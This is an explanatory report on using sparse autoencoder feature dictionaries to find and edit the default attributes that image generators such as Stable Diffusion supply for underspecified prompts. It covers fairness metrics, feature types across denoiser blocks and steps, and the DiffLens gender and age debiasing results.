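# Auditing image generators with sparse feature dictionaries: what the features reveal about a model's implicit assumptions

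## What is an implicit assumption, and how does a sparse dictionary look for one?

An image generator is a computer model that produces pictures, usually from a short written description called a prompt. Prompts leave most of a picture unspecified. "A pack of roses" doesn't specify a colour, but the roses in the picture must have one, and Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator used in much of this research, makes them red. Generators also fill in a nurse's gender, the country a street is in and the number of tiers on a wedding cake. Some researchers now try to find these defaults inside the model by breaking its internal numbers down into a large set of separate, nameable components, called a sparse feature dictionary.

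The term "implicit assumption" comes from *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023). A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open an attribute that the picture must show, and an implicit assumption is what the generator supplies for that attribute. Because the same prompt gives a different picture on every run, the assumption is strictly speaking a distribution, such as the proportions of red and white roses in a hundred pictures. The term describes a regularity in the pictures and doesn't imply that the model believes anything.

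*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses another term, "attribute hallucination", for any attribute in the image that the prompt does not imply, such as the male doctor in a white coat or the tall white wedding cake. The term fits poorly because any picture of a doctor must include details that the prompt leaves open, so practically every one contains a hallucination by this definition. A single picture also cannot show whether the model adds a detail consistently or by chance. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) define "semantic defaults" as distributions over unspecified attributes, which is closer to what anyone can measure.

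Orgad and her co-authors traced the assumptions to correlations in the captioned web images on which the models train. Some are harmless or useful (the sky is blue), some are out of date, and some are stereotyped. For example, only 4% of Stable Diffusion's pictures for "A photo of a CEO" contained women. To change such defaults, their method takes a pair of prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses", and alters 2.2% of the image network's parameters so that the vaguer prompt produces what the more specific one used to. They wrote 147 such pairs as a test set and kept 104, dropping those that the unedited model drew badly. Before editing, a classifier matched 10.5% of the pictures from the vague prompts to the specific description, compared with 98% when the prompt asked for the attribute outright. The unedited model could therefore draw the specific version but rarely did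 unless asked. Editing raised the 10.5% to 88%, but on neighbouring prompts that should have been unaffected, the share of correct pictures fell from 90% to 68%.

Image generators do not always follow explicit requests. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 scenes in three versions, which left an attribute unspecified, requested the stereotype or requested its opposite. When the attribute was unspecified, the generator Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and the opposite in 5%. The 52% does not apply to prompts in general, because the researchers chose these scenes from 4,705 candidates for having a default; about a third of the candidates leaned towards the stereotype. Where all three pictures from a scene's unspecified version showed the stereotype, a request for it succeeded 97% of the time and a request for the opposite 54%. For the prompt "a woman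 mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture sampled. A strong default can therefore override an explicit request as well as supply details the prompt omits. Better prompt-following has not removed the defaults. Of the four generators the researchers scored, GPT Image 2 matched the unspecified prompts most reliably, in 99.6% of its pictures, and had the highest stereotype score.

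### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the generators in this research are diffusion models. To train one, developers add a known amount of random noise to a real picture and train a network, the denoiser, to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Any regularity that helps with the prediction, such as roses usually being red, can end up in the network's weights.

Generation runs the other way:

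1. A text encoder, itself a trained language network, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. The program draws a grid of pure random noise.
3. The denoiser takes the grid, the step number and the text vectors, and estimates how much of the grid is noise. A fixed rule removes part of it.
4. The program repeats step 3, once in the fastest models and some tens of times in the ordinary ones.
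5. In most current systems the grid is a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder now expands it into pixels.

With the prompt and settings fixed, only the noise differs between runs. Whether a particular nurse comes out as a man or a woman therefore depends on how the weights transform that noise under that prompt.

Text influences the image through cross-attention. Each position in the image grid produces a query vector, and each text token produces a key and a value. The network compares the query with all the keys, converts the similarities into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the image position. The position where a petal is forming can thus take in information from the token "roses". Self-attention uses the same arithmetic, but the keys and values come from the other positions in the image, which lets one petal match the next. The parameters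 that Orgad and her co-authors edited are the ones that compute keys and values from text.

Older denoisers are U-Nets, in which one series of blocks shrinks the grid to a narrow bottleneck and a second series expands it again, using both self-attention and cross-attention. Newer ones are mostly diffusion transformers, which cut the grid into patches and pass them through a stack of similar blocks. In some of these, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, text and image tokens attend to one another in a single joint operation, so cross-attention and self-attention are no longer clearly separate.

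An activation is the vector that one layer produces for one image position at one step. In SDXL Turbo, a fast U-Net model, a single block produces 256 activations per step, one for each cell of a 16-by-16 grid. Activations carry information about unstated details before those details are visible. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from activations alone. A typical question is what colour the letter will be when the prompt is just "capital letter a". At step 6 of 28, the model's answers were more accurate than those of a vision-language model that looked at the partly generated image.

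### Counting what comes out

The straightforward way to measure an implicit assumption is an output audit, which does not examine the model's internals. The auditor generates many pictures from one prompt, labels each with a classifier or by eye, and counts the labels. Yin and colleagues did this for 48 objects, using four prompt wordings for each. They generated 64 pictures per combination and had a vision-language model assign each picture one of eleven colours.

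To reduce the counts to one number, researchers often use the fairness discrepancy (FD), which Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, defined as the straight-line distance between the distribution of an attribute in the generated pictures and in a reference:

FD = √[(p₁ − r₁)² + … + (pₙ − rₙ)²]

Here each p is the measured share of a category and each r is its share in the reference. If 90% of the pictures for an occupation show men and 10% show women, and the reference is an even split, each share is off by 0.4 and FD is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FD of 0.564 for gender in Stable Diffusion across four occupations, almost the same as in this example.

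FD doesn't show the direction of a skew, so nine men in ten and nine women in ten give the same value. Its maximum also rises with the number of categories, from 0.71 for two to 0.82 for three and 0.87 for four. The same experiment gave 0.752 for age, which had three classes, and 0.558 for race, which had four. Race and gender look equally skewed, but gender is at 80% of its maximum and race at 64%. FD also depends on the choice of reference. Choi and colleagues had in mind a carefully collected dataset, whereas later work mostly uses an even split, which reflects a view of how pictures ought to be distributed rather than the actual makeup of professions such as nursing or law.

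Labelling errors distort the measured shares. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) treats each measured share as a mixture of correctly and wrongly labelled pictures. In the 90/10 example, a classifier that is right 95% of the time for both genders would give a measured split of 86/14, lowering FD to 0.51 although the generator has not changed. The error can be much larger for less clear-cut attributes. The 52% stereotype rate for Qwen-Image comes from one automatic judge, while a second judge put the rate for the same pictures at 37%, mainly because it answered "neither" much more often. Small samples, by contrast, inflate the measured distance, since two batches from the same generator will differ by chance. In simulations with 64 samples in each batch, Yin and colleagues found that their uncorrected distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, a measure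 related to FD) averaged about 0.2 when the true difference was zero.

Auditors can manage all of this with more pictures and better labels. But an output audit cannot count an attribute that nobody put on the list, or locate the part of the model where a default arises. Researchers hope to do both by studying activations.

### From neurons to features

Interpreting an activation one number (one neuron) at a time mostly fails because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network handles more concepts than it has neurons and stores them as overlapping directions, each spread across many neurons.

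A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned set. In the form that Shi and colleagues use, with h for the activation:

s = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Ds + b

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The encoder matrix E computes one score for every entry in the dictionary, and there are more entries than numbers in h. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction of one entry. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its entry's direction, sums the results, and adds back the constant offset b. Training adjusts E, D and b to bring the rebuilt ĥ as close as possible to h over a very large number of activations. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compares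 TopK with an older variant that has no fixed k and instead adds a penalty on the sum of the scores.

A feature is one entry of the dictionary, made up of a direction and the inputs that switch it on. For example, in *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran SDXL Turbo on 1.5 million prompts, collected 384 million activations from each of four blocks, and trained dictionaries of 5,120 features. In the best versions, at most 160 features could be on at once.

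A small example shows how sparsity selects between descriptions of the same activation. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be written with two features, as 1.2 times (1, 0) plus 1.6 times (0, 1), or with one, as 2 times (0.6, 0.8). Both descriptions are exact, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them. Setting k to 1 allows only the single-feature description. The older penalty also favours it, because its coefficient is 2, while the coefficients of the two-feature description sum to 2.8.

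If (1, 0) stands for a woman, (0, 1) for a nurse, and (0.6, 0.8) for the two together, then the sparse description of a typical nurse picture has one feature on, "female nurse". The "woman" feature is off, although the picture shows a woman, so an auditor who looks only at that feature will miss the default. If a generator draws nearly all its nurses as women, we should expect training to produce a merged feature of this kind, though another training run might keep the two apart. The reconstruction loss determines what a dictionary represents, as *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) points out, and it does not reward a feature for matching a human concept.

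Researchers usually name a feature afterwards by collecting the images, or regions of images, in which it is most active and looking for what they share. A language model can do this comparison. A proper check, which *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes for text models, is whether the name predicts the feature's activity on examples not used to choose the name. Olson and colleagues instead named features by their effects. They strengthened a feature during generation (a form of steering), showed a vision-language model four sample images with and without the change, and asked it for keywords that distinguished them. This gave labels such as "elderly", "neon" and "blonde hair".

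The merged nurse feature shows how naming a feature from its top images can go wrong. If the twenty images that activate it most all show female nurses, "nurse", "woman in uniform" and "female nurse" fit equally well, and a hurried auditor will write down "nurse". To tell which label is right, the auditor needs pictures of male nurses or of women in other uniforms, which a generator with a strong default seldom makes.

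An auditor who already knows which attribute to look for can use a simpler tool, the linear probe. This is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and predicts a label from the sum. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) applies linear probes to implicit assumptions. The researchers generate images from an underspecified prompt, such as "a photo of a person", and save the activations. An external classifier then labels the finished images, for instance as male or female. For each layer and step, the researchers fit a probe that predicts this label from the activation, averaged over the image. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but not that the generator uses it.

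Because a dictionary is trained without labels, it could reveal a default that nobody had thought to look for, which a probe trained on labels could not. Both methods need varied pictures, however, and a stronger default leaves fewer counterexamples to learn from. For age, Zaleska and colleagues found that the general prompt produced too few old people to train on, so they had to add prompts like "a person with gray hair".

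### Three places to train a dictionary

"A dictionary of an image generator" can mean three rather different objects, depending on where the activations come from.

Surkov and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries on activations in the denoiser, which combines the prompt with the noise. Each image position has its own activation, so a map can show where in the picture each feature is active. In principle, such a dictionary can show that a feature for some unstated attribute was active in one run but not the next, at which step, and in which region. This requires access to the model's weights and covers only the chosen layers, which here were four of the eleven blocks that read the prompt. Generating an image over many steps also complicates training. Some researchers train a separate dictionary for each step. Surkov and colleagues trained on one-step generation and reused the result for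 longer runs, while Yeung and colleagues train on the whole sequence of steps at once. Dictionaries also leave some of the activations unexplained. To compare with their own method, Yeung and colleagues trained an ordinary dictionary on whole sequences from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations, and an implicit assumption could be in the other 42%.

A sparse dictionary can be trained on the text encoder, which processes the prompt before any picture exists. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one on 257,478 short biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 occupations. For each occupation, they averaged the feature scores of the men's biographies and of the women's, and took the difference as that occupation's gender direction. This method can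 show whether the encoder already places "nurse" nearer to the female texts, but not why one picture of a nurse shows a man and the next a woman, because the encoder returns identical vectors for the same prompt. It also misses anything the denoiser adds. Newer encoders seem harder to interpret. Olson and colleagues could steer Stable Diffusion 1.4 with text-encoder features, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, many of the features they found had no clear meaning.

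The last option needs only the generator's pictures. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, a separate vision model that turns finished pictures into vectors. They took real photographs with captions, had a generator draw a new picture from each caption, and compared how strongly each feature activated in the two sets. The generator must fill in whatever the caption leaves out, and may do so differently from the photograph, so a consistent difference between the sets is evidence of an implicit assumption. The method would work on a commercial generator whose weights are secret. It is an output audit that uses a learned list of attributes instead of a hand-written one. Because the features come from DINOv2, they describe what the pictures contain and miss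 any default that DINOv2 does not register.

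## What do the features inside an image generator stand for?

Surkov and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a denoiser's features respond to. They switched off the eleven SDXL Turbo blocks that read the prompt, one at a time, and trained dictionaries for the four whose removal changed the pictures most. Each dictionary decomposes its block's update, which is the block's output minus its input. The researchers then studied the images that activated each feature most strongly and the effects of steering with it.

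The four blocks have different roles:

- **The composition block** (down.2.1 in the paper's notation) has features for whole objects and settings. Switching off the block changes the size, orientation and framing of everything in the picture.
- **The middle block** (mid.0) has features for places such as the lower right of a face or the border of the image. Changing them has little visible effect, and the researchers call its role unclear.
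- **The detail block** (up.0.0) has features for small local things, such as buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw.
- **The style block** (up.0.1) has features for colour, light and texture. One of them puts tiger stripes on a pirate's face if the researchers apply it there.

One of the paper's test prompts asks for a "cinematic shot of a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a BBQ party". The paper describes the nine most active features in each of four blocks, 36 in all. By a rough count from those descriptions, 14 respond to objects, people or settings, 8 to parts of things, 8 to light, colour or texture, and 3 to positions in the frame. The other 3 have no clear description. About ten of the 36 are the kind an auditor looks for, because they concern things that the prompt doesn't mention, such as strings of lights, tents and people in the background. Weakening the relevant features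 in the composition block removed the lights, the tents and the people.

Surkov and colleagues tested whether the pictures that activate a feature have something in common. They took ten pictures from each feature's top 5% and compared them using CLIP, a model that scores how similar images and texts are. The average similarity was between 0.70 and 0.76, depending on the block. It was 0.65 to 0.67 for single neurons, 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures from the same prompt. Features are therefore modestly more specific than neurons.

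An inactive feature is weaker evidence than an active one. For the composition block, the vision-language model GPT-4o wrote a caption for each feature, and the researchers generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to that caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% of random ones. Some captions were probably wrong, and the generator doesn't always follow the prompt. But a feature can also be inactive when the picture shows what the feature is named for, as in the nurse example.

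### Testing features by editing pictures

To measure what features do to pictures, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark of 296 prompt pairs. It covers nine kinds of edit, with between 20 pairs (changing a pose) and 47 pairs (changing a style) for each. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a cute bunny and the second for a cute pig. The generator draws both from the same noise, and a segmentation model marks the animal in each picture. The researchers then score every feature by how much more of the activity it accounts for in the pig than in the bunny:

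γ = s(pig) / Σs(pig) − s(bunny) / Σs(bunny)

Here, s is the feature's average score inside the marked region, and the sums run over all features. Finally, they generate the bunny image again while adding the features with the highest γ and subtracting those with the lowest. A good edit brings the picture closer to the pig prompt and changes little else. They measure the first with CLIP and the second with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look.

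For a given amount of change, dictionary features came closer to the new prompt than neurons did in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, because the object often reappeared elsewhere. In the same eight categories, features also outperformed the much simpler method of adding the whole difference between the two sets of activations, although the researchers describe that method as highly effective too. The samples are small, and the researchers kept only pairs where the generator had drawn both prompts properly and the segmentation had worked.

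The ranking mostly picked features from the style block for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from the detail block for the rest. It seldom picked features from the composition block. This surprised the researchers, because those features had strong effects when the researchers edited pictures by hand. The ranking probably seldom picked them because the two prompts use the same noise and nearly all the same words, so the compositions hardly differ.

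### The same feature at another step

Surkov and colleagues applied their one-step dictionaries, without retraining, to four-step SDXL Turbo and to the ordinary SDXL model with 20 steps. The dictionaries still reconstructed the activations well, and after the first few steps the active features changed little from one step to the next. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning. In the longer runs, features from the style block started to work later than those from the composition block.

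To study the question of time directly, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate dictionaries for the beginning, middle and end of 50-step runs of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To name the features, they had vision models outline and label the objects in pictures from 40,000 prompts. They gave a feature an object's name if the region where the feature was active matched the object's outline closely enough. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

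They then used the named features to predict where the objects in 5,000 new prompts would appear. At the first step, predictions from the U-Net's bottleneck had an average IoU of about 0.26. Two regions of equal size with that score share about 41% of their area, so the predictions are rough, and always guessing the middle of the frame would get part of that score. But at this point the denoiser's own estimate of the picture showed nothing recognisable. The score levelled off by the middle of the run, partly because the automatic outlines used as the correct answers were imprecise.

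A prompt like "an apple in a basket" doesn't specify the apple's position, so the generator supplies the layout. To find out how long the layout remains undecided during generation, Tinaz and colleagues strengthened an object's features in one quarter of the image and removed them elsewhere. In a separate test on 1,000 prompts, they strengthened features for a cartoon look, beaches and paintings across the whole image.

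| Result of the change | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object appeared in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Picture moved closer to the chosen look | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Visible difference from the original (LPIPS) | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The style percentages rest on a lenient standard, because any rise in CLIP similarity counted as a success. The average rise was 0.021 in the middle of the run and only 0.006 or 0.007 at either end. The layout comparison is also uneven, since the early changes were ten times as strong as the middle ones. But even the weaker middle changes distorted the picture without moving the object. In one case, a teacup turned into a book while the large book that was supposed to move stayed where it was.

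An auditor can therefore rely on a feature's name only at the step where someone checked it. When Tinaz and colleagues strengthened the cartoon feature in the middle of the run, the picture looked more like a cartoon. Strengthening the feature with the matching name at the first step rearranged the scene but didn't change the style. An auditor who saw that feature active at the first step would be wrong to conclude that the generator was planning a cartoon. Feature numbers don't match across steps either, because each step has its own dictionary. Feature 524 in the middle dictionary, which responds to sea and sand, has no particular connection to feature 524 in the early one. The researchers had to match features across steps by comparing the names they had given them. Those names were less precise early on, when the objects listed under a single feature had less to do with one another.

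Yeung and colleagues designed their residualized temporal SAE so that one feature could span the whole run. Much of an activation carries over from earlier in the run. In their data from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which sampled six moments of a 50-step run, a linear prediction from the previous moment accounted for 67% of the variance. Their method subtracts this prediction and trains the dictionary on the first activation together with the remainders:

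rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation at moment i, and Wᵢ and cᵢ are the parameters of the fitted prediction. If a detail enters at the third moment and then persists predictably, it appears only in r₃, and one feature tied to that moment can represent it.

To test this, they switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. The five features that changed most identified the right point in 60% of 1,160 runs. An ordinary dictionary trained on whole runs managed 25%, which is no better than chance. However, the method reconstructed the activations less well, capturing 47% of the variance compared with 58% for the ordinary dictionary. The five features also didn't show what kind of edit had taken place, so an auditor could use them to estimate when a change happened but would still have to work out what had changed.

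### Diffusion transformers

The standard method for training feature dictionaries had to be modified to work well on diffusion transformers. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025) describes dictionaries trained on activations from FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. The first dictionaries explained more than 60% of the variance, but over 99% of their features never activated, because nearly all the variance lay in a few directions and the dictionaries mainly captured those. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally reduced the share of inactive features to below 30%. Without this correction, a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss nearly everything an auditor might want to find.

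The researchers also tried a different kind of dictionary, called ITDA, whose entries are activations copied from the generator instead of learned directions. The two kinds were about equally easy for a vision-language model to describe. When the researchers inspected the features by hand, they saw that ITDA's mostly covered colours, textures and regions, while the sparse autoencoder had more concrete objects, such as hats and faces. Steering worked only if the prompt was already close to the feature. For example, an anime feature changed images generated from "A cartoon" but had no effect with a prompt like "A person".

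In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) gave the dictionary for another transformer, PixArt, information about the current step. Before encoding each activation, they scaled and shifted it by amounts that depended on the step. This lowered the error on new data only a little, from 0.0126 to 0.0102. The step seems to matter more in FLUX.1. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained a related kind of network on that model to predict a layer's output from its input, and reports that leaving out the step doubled the error for text activations or required several times as many active features. *D-Scope* (2026) also applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion transformers.

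Huang and colleagues report features for "near", "far" and "shadow", for Rococo buildings with their windows and doors, and for an eagle's beak. They found these by collecting 1,000 images of each chosen concept and looking for what the activations had in common. This is good evidence that PixArt represents these concepts, but it can't show how much of the dictionary is devoted to concepts like these, or what the researchers would have found if they hadn't chosen the concepts in advance.

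### The pictures used for training

The pictures used to train a dictionary affect which features it contains. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and colleagues (2024) passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a little noise and an empty prompt. With photographs of cats and dogs, features in the bottleneck grouped animals by their position in the frame, features in a later layer separated the breeds, and features in the layer after that responded to textures such as grass. With photographs of 101 quite different kinds of object, the bottleneck features separated the kinds, such as ships from elephants, and features in the layer that had separated breeds responded to sketches and white backgrounds.

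So whether the bottleneck represents layout depends on the collection of photographs. Kim and colleagues suggest that shape alone is enough to tell a ship from an elephant, whereas telling two breeds of dog apart takes finer detail. They report that the denoising step and the generator's own training data also change how fine-grained the information is. An auditor interested in street scenes would be unwise to rely on a dictionary trained on pets. Another drawback of using real photographs is that they show what the generator can represent but not what it would have drawn by itself.

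### Attaching features to chosen concepts

An unlabelled dictionary may have no clear feature for the attribute an auditor cares about. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds supervision to an ordinary dictionary, which has 65,536 features in the main test. For each concept, such as smiling, it uses 1,000 real images and a pair of text descriptions to fit a linear map from the features to the change in activation that would add the concept to an image. It then assigns the features with the largest weights in this map to the concept.

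The results suggest that even simple concepts are spread over many features. For five facial attributes, a classifier that used only the best feature was right 66% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With sixteen features it reached 99% for smiling but only 82% for a big nose, although according to the paper's text all five were above 93%. An auditor who relied on the single best "smiling" feature would misjudge about one face in three.

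He and colleagues tested generators that draw only faces, dogs or churches and take no text prompt, so we don't yet know whether the method works for underspecified prompts. The method also requires someone to choose the concept beforehand, as a linear probe does.

### Sorting the features

The features in these papers fall into six rough types.

| Type | Reported examples | Mostly about |
|---|---|---|
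| Layout | Image border, right side of the frame (Surkov and colleagues); pets in similar positions (Kim and colleagues); near and far (Huang and colleagues) | The picture |
| Object or setting | Sneakers, luxury kitchens (Surkov and colleagues); hats (Shabalin and colleagues) | The world |
| Part | Collars, buttons (Surkov and colleagues); an eagle's beak (Huang and colleagues) | The world |
| Texture and colour | Tiger stripes, wood (Surkov and colleagues); grass (Kim and colleagues) | Either |
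| Style | Cartoon, painting (Tinaz and colleagues); anime (Shabalin and colleagues) | The picture |
| Photographic convention | White backgrounds (Kim and colleagues); necklaces on display busts (Yeung and colleagues) | Either |

Some features fit none of these categories. Tinaz and colleagues found a few that activate in one corner or along one edge of the image, whatever it shows. They suspect that these features reduce the dictionary's error when there are too few meaningful features to make up the required number.

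At least fifteen of twenty features sampled from the composition block describe things in the world, and so may bear on a model's assumptions about it. Surkov and colleagues print GPT-4o's captions for the block's first ten and last ten features, which amount to a random sample because training starts from random values. Ten of the features stand for objects, clothes or furnishings, and five for settings or groups of people. Of the rest, two stand for textures, two for actions or arrangements ("handling or manipulating various objects") and one for a type of picture, the technical diagram. None of the captions mentions a person's gender, age or race, or a country.

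The proportion is lower across all four blocks. In the sloth example, 22 of the 36 features concern objects, settings or parts, and 11 concern light, colour, texture or position. Only the features for things the prompt didn't mention, about ten of them, are evidence of a default. The two samples contain only 56 features, while a set of four such dictionaries has 20,480. The captions also come from the one block whose features GPT-4o could describe well, which favours things that are easy to name.

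Most features about the world show only what the generator can represent. A feature for luxury kitchens, for example, becomes evidence of an assumption if the plain prompt "a kitchen" repeatedly activates it. Features for photographic conventions are harder to interpret, even when plain prompts repeatedly activate them. If a generator puts every necklace on a display bust, it has probably learned how shops photograph necklaces, but an auditor could easily mistake that for an assumption about how people wear them.

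## What do features show about gender, age and race?

None of GPT-4o's sampled captions mentioned a person's gender, age or race. To find features for these attributes, researchers usually search the dictionary with labelled examples. DiffLens (Shi and colleagues) searches a dictionary of the denoiser, and SAE Debias (Wu and colleagues) searches a dictionary of the text encoder.

### How DiffLens finds its features

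Shi and colleagues applied DiffLens to Stable Diffusion and to P2, a generator that takes no prompt and draws only faces, which it learned from photographs of celebrities. The method has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the U-Net's bottleneck. The dictionary has 4,096 features for the face model and 5,120 for Stable Diffusion. On the face model, 32 features can be on at once.
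2. Train a small linear classifier on the same activations to predict what the finished picture will show, for instance a man or a woman.
3. Score every feature by its contribution to the classifier's output, add up the scores over 1,000 pictures and all steps, and keep the highest-scoring features (30 in the main face-model test).
4. Strengthen or weaken those features while the generator draws new pictures.

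The same dictionary is used at every step, on the assumption that a feature keeps its meaning throughout the run. Tinaz and colleagues' findings on early and late features make that doubtful.

The third step uses a technique known as integrated gradients. The score of feature i in picture x is:

S(sᵢ; x) = (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂sᵢ dα

Here s lists the activity of every feature for the picture, and s′ is a baseline for comparison, which is all zeros for the face model and tailored to each input for Stable Diffusion. F is the classifier's probability for a class such as "male". The derivative measures how fast that probability rises when feature i alone becomes slightly more active. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the features move together from the baseline to their actual values, and the integral averages the derivative along the way. Multiplying by (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) accounts for how far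 feature i moved.

Suppose the classifier gives "male" a probability of 50% at the baseline and 95% for the actual picture. At 95%, a slightly heavier moustache hardly changes the output, so the derivative there would make the moustache look unimportant. Averaging the derivative along the path from the baseline includes points where the probability was closer to 50% and the moustache had more effect. It also makes the scores add up to the total change of 45 percentage points. If short hair adds 1.6 to the classifier's weighted sum and the moustache adds 1.4, their scores are about 24 and 21 points.

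The classifier is linear until its final step, which converts the result into a probability. For an attribute with two classes, the formula therefore ranks the features within one picture by their change in activity multiplied by how well their direction matches the classifier's weights. This means DiffLens picks out the active features that best match a linear probe. The report later considers whether an auditor learns more from these features than from the probe.

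In the last step, the researchers multiply each selected feature's activity by a number β, or add β to it. They then decode only the change and add it to the original activation, so anything the dictionary failed to reconstruct stays unchanged. In Stable Diffusion, they choose one class at random, such as "female" or "old", for each batch of pictures and strengthen only that class's features.

The dictionary for Stable Diffusion came from 100,000 pictures whose prompts named a gender, age or race as well as an occupation. Naming these attributes produces counterexamples that would otherwise be scarce, such as male nurses. But the features describe how Stable Diffusion draws an attribute when asked to, which may differ from how it chooses one when the prompt doesn't specify it.

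### What happened to the skew

Shi and colleagues tested the face model on 10,000 pictures per attribute. For Stable Diffusion, they used the prompt "a face of a" followed by doctor, firefighter, nurse or receptionist, with 500 pictures for each, and averaged the results. They used an even split as the reference for both models.

| Generator | Attribute (classes) | FD before | FD after | Highest possible FD |
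|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face model | Gender (2) | 0.226 | 0.002 | 0.71 |
| Face model | Age (3) | 0.592 | 0.401 | 0.82 |
| Face model | Race (4) | 0.718 | 0.447 | 0.87 |
| Stable Diffusion | Gender (2) | 0.564 | 0.046 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion | Age (3) | 0.752 | 0.049 | 0.82 |
| Stable Diffusion | Race (4) | 0.558 | 0.401 | 0.87 |

For gender, the face model went from roughly a 66/34 split to an even one. Its FD fell to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, since even a perfectly balanced generator would show about 0.006 by chance in 10,000 pictures. But adjusting β could produce anything from almost all men to almost all women, so some value in between had to give an even split. The number of features needed is more informative. Ten of the 4,096 controlled the ratio about as well as thirty, with an FD of 0.003.

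FD can also fall because individual faces become more ambiguous, even if the mix of men and women is no more even. Shi and colleagues calculated the shares by averaging the classifier's probabilities, not by counting its labels, so a hundred faces each rated 50% male and 50% female would score as perfectly balanced. The sample pictures mostly show recognisable men and women, but FD alone can't distinguish a balanced mix from a set of ambiguous faces.

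The age result for Stable Diffusion is hard to reconcile with the published settings for age. Those settings multiply the "old" features by 3 and leave the "young" and "adult" features unchanged, so only about a third of the pictures would change. That could explain the modest improvement in the face model. But in Stable Diffusion, the other two-thirds would be as skewed as before and FD should stay above 0.2, so the researchers must have used other settings to reach 0.049.

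To find out which parts of the method mattered, Shi and colleagues repeated the gender test on the face model using single neurons instead of features, and using the most active units instead of those with the highest attribution scores. They also measured picture quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs (lower is better), and used CLIP to measure how similar each picture remained to its original.

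| What they changed | How they chose it | FD | FID | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.226 | 33.4 | – |
| Neurons | Activity | 0.190 | 34.3 | 0.81 |
| Features | Activity | 0.303 | 32.7 | 0.94 |
| Neurons | Attribution | 0.072 | 41.7 | 0.86 |
| Features | Attribution | 0.002 | 31.9 | 0.95 |

Without the classifier, using the dictionary made the skew worse. Attribution lowered FD to 0.072 even with ordinary neurons, but it clearly reduced picture quality. So locating gender depended mostly on the labels, while the dictionary made it possible to change gender without damaging the rest of the face. These results don't suggest that a dictionary can reveal a gender default by itself, but the test covers only one attribute in one model.

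The correction also works better on some prompts than others. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, ran DiffLens on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a wider range of prompts. On prompts written by people, the share of men fell from 53% to 31%. The 53% is an average, so individual prompts may have been skewed in opposite directions, but at 31% the correction overshot. They also had a language model search for neutral-sounding prompts that would produce as many men, or as many women, as possible. With DiffLens running, the strongest male skew found in a set of prompts fell from 91% men to 67%, while the strongest female skew rose slightly, from 66% women to 71%.

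### Short hair, moustaches and side poses

Shi and colleagues looked at how some of the selected features changed pictures and gave them names by hand, including "short hair", "mustache", "side pose", "head down" and "smile". The first two affected perceived gender. Side pose was relevant to both gender and age, which the researchers attribute to its frequency in pictures of older men. They see the poses as reflecting social norms of photographing men in dynamic or indirect poses and showing women as younger and more polished.

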